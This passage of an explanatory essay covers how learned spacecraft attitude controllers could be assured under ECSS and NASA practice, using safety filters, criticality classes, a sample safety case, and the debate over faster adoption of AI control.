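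Flight tests alone cannot close this gap. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of flying for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a controller must fly without failure for

$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

As an example of a safety target, ECSS cites a limit for aircraft of one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flight alone would take about 340,000 years. Demonstrating even a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours would take more than three years of continuous flight, and any change to the controller would restart the count. An agency therefore needs evidence other than a count of successes, such as a proof about a filter.

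The US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office formed a group on trusted autonomy in 2019. The group developed Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels, which rate a system on two scales, readiness and trust. The usual scale, NASA's technology readiness levels, runs from 1 to 9, and the top level requires documented results from mission operations. NASA's scale suits hardware because engineers can measure its size, weight and power directly. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an autonomous system is harder to rate because it must make good decisions in circumstances that nobody can fully list in advance. Someone also has to give it authority that a person used to hold.

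A system is trustworthy if it is competent enough for its authority and for the consequences of its actions, while trust is a person's willingness to rely on it. Operators who trust a system too much use it where it works badly, and those with too little trust switch it off even when it works. People tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. A filter that intervenes for no visible reason could therefore make operators less willing to use a safe controller.

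STARS addressed trust through both the filter and the operator's role. The operator supervises the satellite without approving each command. Before or during a mission, the operator can choose among networks trained for different priorities and set the limits the filter enforces. If the result is unacceptable, scripted commands from the ground can override the network.

This makes the system easier to direct but enlarges the safety case. The STARS filter handled 14 constraints, and engineers would have to show that it can enforce every combination of limits the interface accepts. The team designed the interface with advice from Space Force personnel but left studies of its effectiveness to future work, so it is not yet clear whether the interface helps operators trust the satellite to the right degree.

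### Which rules are binding

ECSS publishes standards, which contain requirements, and handbooks, which contain advice. A standard binds a supplier once a contract cites it. Ansys, a simulation software company, describes the two main software standards as normative documents for direct use in tenders and business agreements. Projects can tailor the standards to their needs.

The current ECSS standards for software engineering, ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1 (ECSS, 2025), and software product assurance, ECSS-Q-ST-80C Rev.2, were both issued on 30 April 2025. Other standards cover dependability and safety. The safety standard, *Space product assurance* (ECSS, 2017), defines what a project must achieve but lets the project decide how to organise the work, so engineers can propose a filter as the means of meeting a safety requirement.

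The machine learning handbook is not binding. When ECSS wrote it, neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished standards for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. The handbook also predates both revised software standards, so a project should check any definition it borrows against the current editions.

Hobbs and colleagues summarise two processes from NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*. Qualification shows that a design will meet its requirements in the expected environment, with tests at the extremes. Certification is an audit of the evidence. A project qualifies a design once, and repeats the process only if the design changes. If the network's weights count as part of the design, the network would need a new qualification after each retraining, while an unchanged filter could keep its existing qualification.

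The US military's risk matrix combines a hazard's severity with its probability. A catastrophic hazard rates as high risk if it is occasional, serious if remote and medium if improbable, and it cannot rate lower unless engineers eliminate it. A filter makes a collision less likely but no less severe, so it can reduce the risk of a catastrophic collision only to medium. The military standard also bases software's criticality partly on how much control the software has, so giving the network less authority can lower its criticality.

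### What ECSS recommends for a learned controller

The handbook concentrates on networks that learn from existing data, and much of its advice is about the quality of that data. An RL policy gets its data from a simulator, so engineers have to check the simulated conditions instead. ECSS recommends defining an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system may operate. For InnoCube's network, engineers could start with the ranges of inertia and initial spin used in training.

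ECSS then recommends a failure analysis that treats the trained network as a single unit, so engineers don't need to know how it works inside. They ask what happens if the network performs its function wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all, and if its inputs are missing, incorrect or out of range. If a failure could cause the loss of the mission or something worse, they should consider ways to contain it, such as a safety cage.

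One recommendation is "Do not mitigate ML [machine learning] with more ML". The CubeSat's watchdog is a statistical model fitted to simulation data, so under this advice it could warn operators but should not be relied on to meet the safety requirement. The advice also counts against using a neural network as a backup controller, although the mathematics of an implicit filter would allow one, because the filter checks each escape before relying on it.

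ECSS warns that a handover can take the craft through other unsafe states before it reaches a safe one. A PD law that takes over from a network might stop a dangerous spin but sweep the camera across the Sun. Engineers therefore have to analyse the states the craft passes through as well as the final one.

In one example, the handbook suggests that a docking craft needs its safety cage only close to the target, and that a distance measurement could switch the cage on. The switch should depend on stopping distance as well as range. If the cage switched on 20 m from the keep-out sphere, it would start too late for the 12 kg inspection craft, which needs 24 m to stop from 2 m/s. The switch should also take its range from a source the network doesn't use. DART's navigation data put the target 130 m away at the moment of impact, so the same switch using that data would never have turned the cage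 on.

### Giving the safety requirement to the filter

The main argument for hybrid designs is that a small, verified filter can meet the safety requirement, so the network can be held to a less demanding standard of evidence. ECSS sorts software into four criticality classes, from A, the strictest, to D. The class depends on the worst consequence of a failure and on whether the design includes a compensating provision, which is hardware, software or an operating procedure that protects against that failure. The table applies these rules to a network with and without a software filter that qualifies as a compensating provision.

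| Worst result of a failure | Network alone | Network with filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of life or of a crewed vehicle | A | B | A |
| Loss of the mission, or major damage to another spacecraft in the operation | B | C | B |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D | C |

Adding the filter lowers the network by one class, and the filter takes the class that the network would otherwise have had. This is usually worthwhile, because the filter is smaller and engineers can trace its requirements to its code. For docking with a crewed station, the filter also determines whether the handbook's guidance applies to the network, since ECSS excludes class A software from it. The network's class depends only on the design and on what a failure could cause, not on probability, so a long record of successful flights would not lower it.

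The argument depends on the filter being independent of the network. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network gives a dangerous command in 1 of every 100 manoeuvres and that its filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through in

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=1\ \text{in } 100{,}000\ \text{manoeuvres}.$$

Now suppose the network and the filter share a gyroscope that sticks at a low reading in 1 of every 10,000 manoeuvres. When it sticks, the network spins the craft too fast and the filter does not detect the error. This adds 10 failures per 100,000 manoeuvres, raising the total from 1 to 11. Making the network ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to 10.1, whereas giving the filter its own gyroscope could prevent most of the failures.

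For class B applications, ECSS advises limiting the resources that the network and the cage share, including power, memory and data connections. InnoCube's cage ran as a separate module within the attitude-control software, and both relied on the same gyroscopes. This sharing was reasonable for a satellite that could safely idle, but it would be a weak basis for a class B argument. On AFRL's CubeSat, the guardrails ran in shadow mode and could not act, so they could not have served as a compensating provision on that flight.

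Engineers must also show that the filter's assumptions about thrust, timing and sensor errors hold on the real craft. If they cannot, the filter no longer compensates for the network's failures, and the network returns to the higher class.

Even an independent filter with sound assumptions does not ensure that the mission succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery guardrails, which only prevent a particular violation, from reversionary guardrails, which switch to another controller that can complete the task. If a servicing craft must dock for its mission to succeed, a recovery filter can prevent a collision, but the mission still fails if the network never completes the docking. That failure puts the network in class B. To bring it down to class C, the team needs to cover this failure too, for example with a classical controller that can complete the docking.

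A team that has such a controller must explain why it wants to fly the network at all. Saving fuel or time could justify using the network. A team without such a controller would have to assure the network's performance to class B, but formal verification cannot yet handle networks that control both position and attitude.

### A sample safety case

A hypothetical observation satellite flies alone and carries a camera that direct sunlight would ruin. A learned policy commands the wheel torques. A filter keeps the camera pointed at least 40° away from the Sun and the rotation rate below 2° per second. The backup is a PD law that turns the satellite along a planned path to avoid pointing the camera at the Sun. Losing the camera would end the mission, so the filter and backup are in class B and the learned policy is in class C.

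| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limits cover every serious hazard | Failure analysis, and a review with operators and the camera's builders | A hazard that nobody thought of |
| The filter keeps both limits from every state in its safe set | Proof, code verification, and simulations near the wheels' top speed | Errors in the model or the specification |
| The craft matches the filter's assumptions | Measured wheel torque, sensor errors and worst computing times | Ageing wheels, or a delay longer than any measured |
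| A network failure cannot disable the filter | Separate processor and sensors, and tests with injected faults | A shared power supply or design error |
| The backup can take over safely | Analysis of the planned path, and a flight test with an artificial limit | Handovers from unusual states |
| The satellite will take the images it needs | Closed-loop tests of the network, and a backup that can also point the camera | Rare failures, or frequent interventions that use up observing time |

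The first five rows concern safety, and only the last depends on how well the network performs. An agency could therefore accept considerable uncertainty about the network, provided the backup can deliver enough images. It should be less flexible about the second row, because a craft can start within every limit and still break one later, as McQuinn and colleagues found in simulation.

The case also needs to be maintained during operation. ECSS recommends monitoring the network, because worn sensors or failed actuators can expose it to conditions it was not tested in. When the cage rejects a command, the software should record the inputs and outputs of both the network and the cage. ECSS also suggests running an updated network in shadow mode alongside the old one, then giving it a small share of the work before it takes over. On a single satellite, that could mean using the new network for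 only a few easy manoeuvres at first.

Learning in flight would need a different case. ECSS considers training on board unlikely in the near future and leaves it outside the handbook's scope. Hobbs and colleagues expect onboard training to follow an intermediate stage in which engineers retrain networks on the ground and upload them periodically. Once a network can change between tests, most of the evidence in the last row no longer applies after each change, and the safety argument depends almost entirely on the filter and other monitors.

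### The dispute over faster adoption

In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) argues that satellite constellations are becoming too large for human operators to manage and asks whether the industry will let AI help. The number of objects in the part of Earth-Moon space closer to Earth is also rising exponentially, and Hobbs and colleagues consider it infeasible to keep staffing a control room for every spacecraft there.

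The trust gap strengthens the advocates' argument. Waiting produces no flight evidence, so caution alone will never make learned control trustworthy. A cheap satellite that can safely switch its controller off is a good place to gather that evidence, and InnoCube gathered some without harm. Conventional software does not guarantee safety either, as DART's collision showed.

In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep human travellers safe. In *Space tech*, Camp (2026) concludes that AI should do the heavy computation while human experts make the final decision.

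That division of labour works for planning a mission but not for a control loop. InnoCube's network chose a new command every second, so nobody could have approved each torque. People can still decide which network flies, what limits apply and when the experiment ends, as they would under STARS. A filter can handle an unprecedented command from the network, but an unprecedented change in the spacecraft is harder because it may invalidate the filter's assumptions as well.

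The sceptics' better reply is that the need for autonomy does not establish a need for learned control. Large constellations are short of people to plan and supervise operations, but a PD law already points a satellite without human help, so replacing it with a network would not save operators any time. The staffing argument supports automating planning, fault diagnosis and scheduling, and some of that software may use no machine learning.

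The case for learned control is stronger where the controller balances several aims at once, as it did on the CubeSat. A fair test would still compare it with a classical planner or optimiser that engineers have tuned for the same task, and none of the three flights included that comparison. An agency could reasonably ask for it in the next demonstration, along with a filter that has the authority to act.
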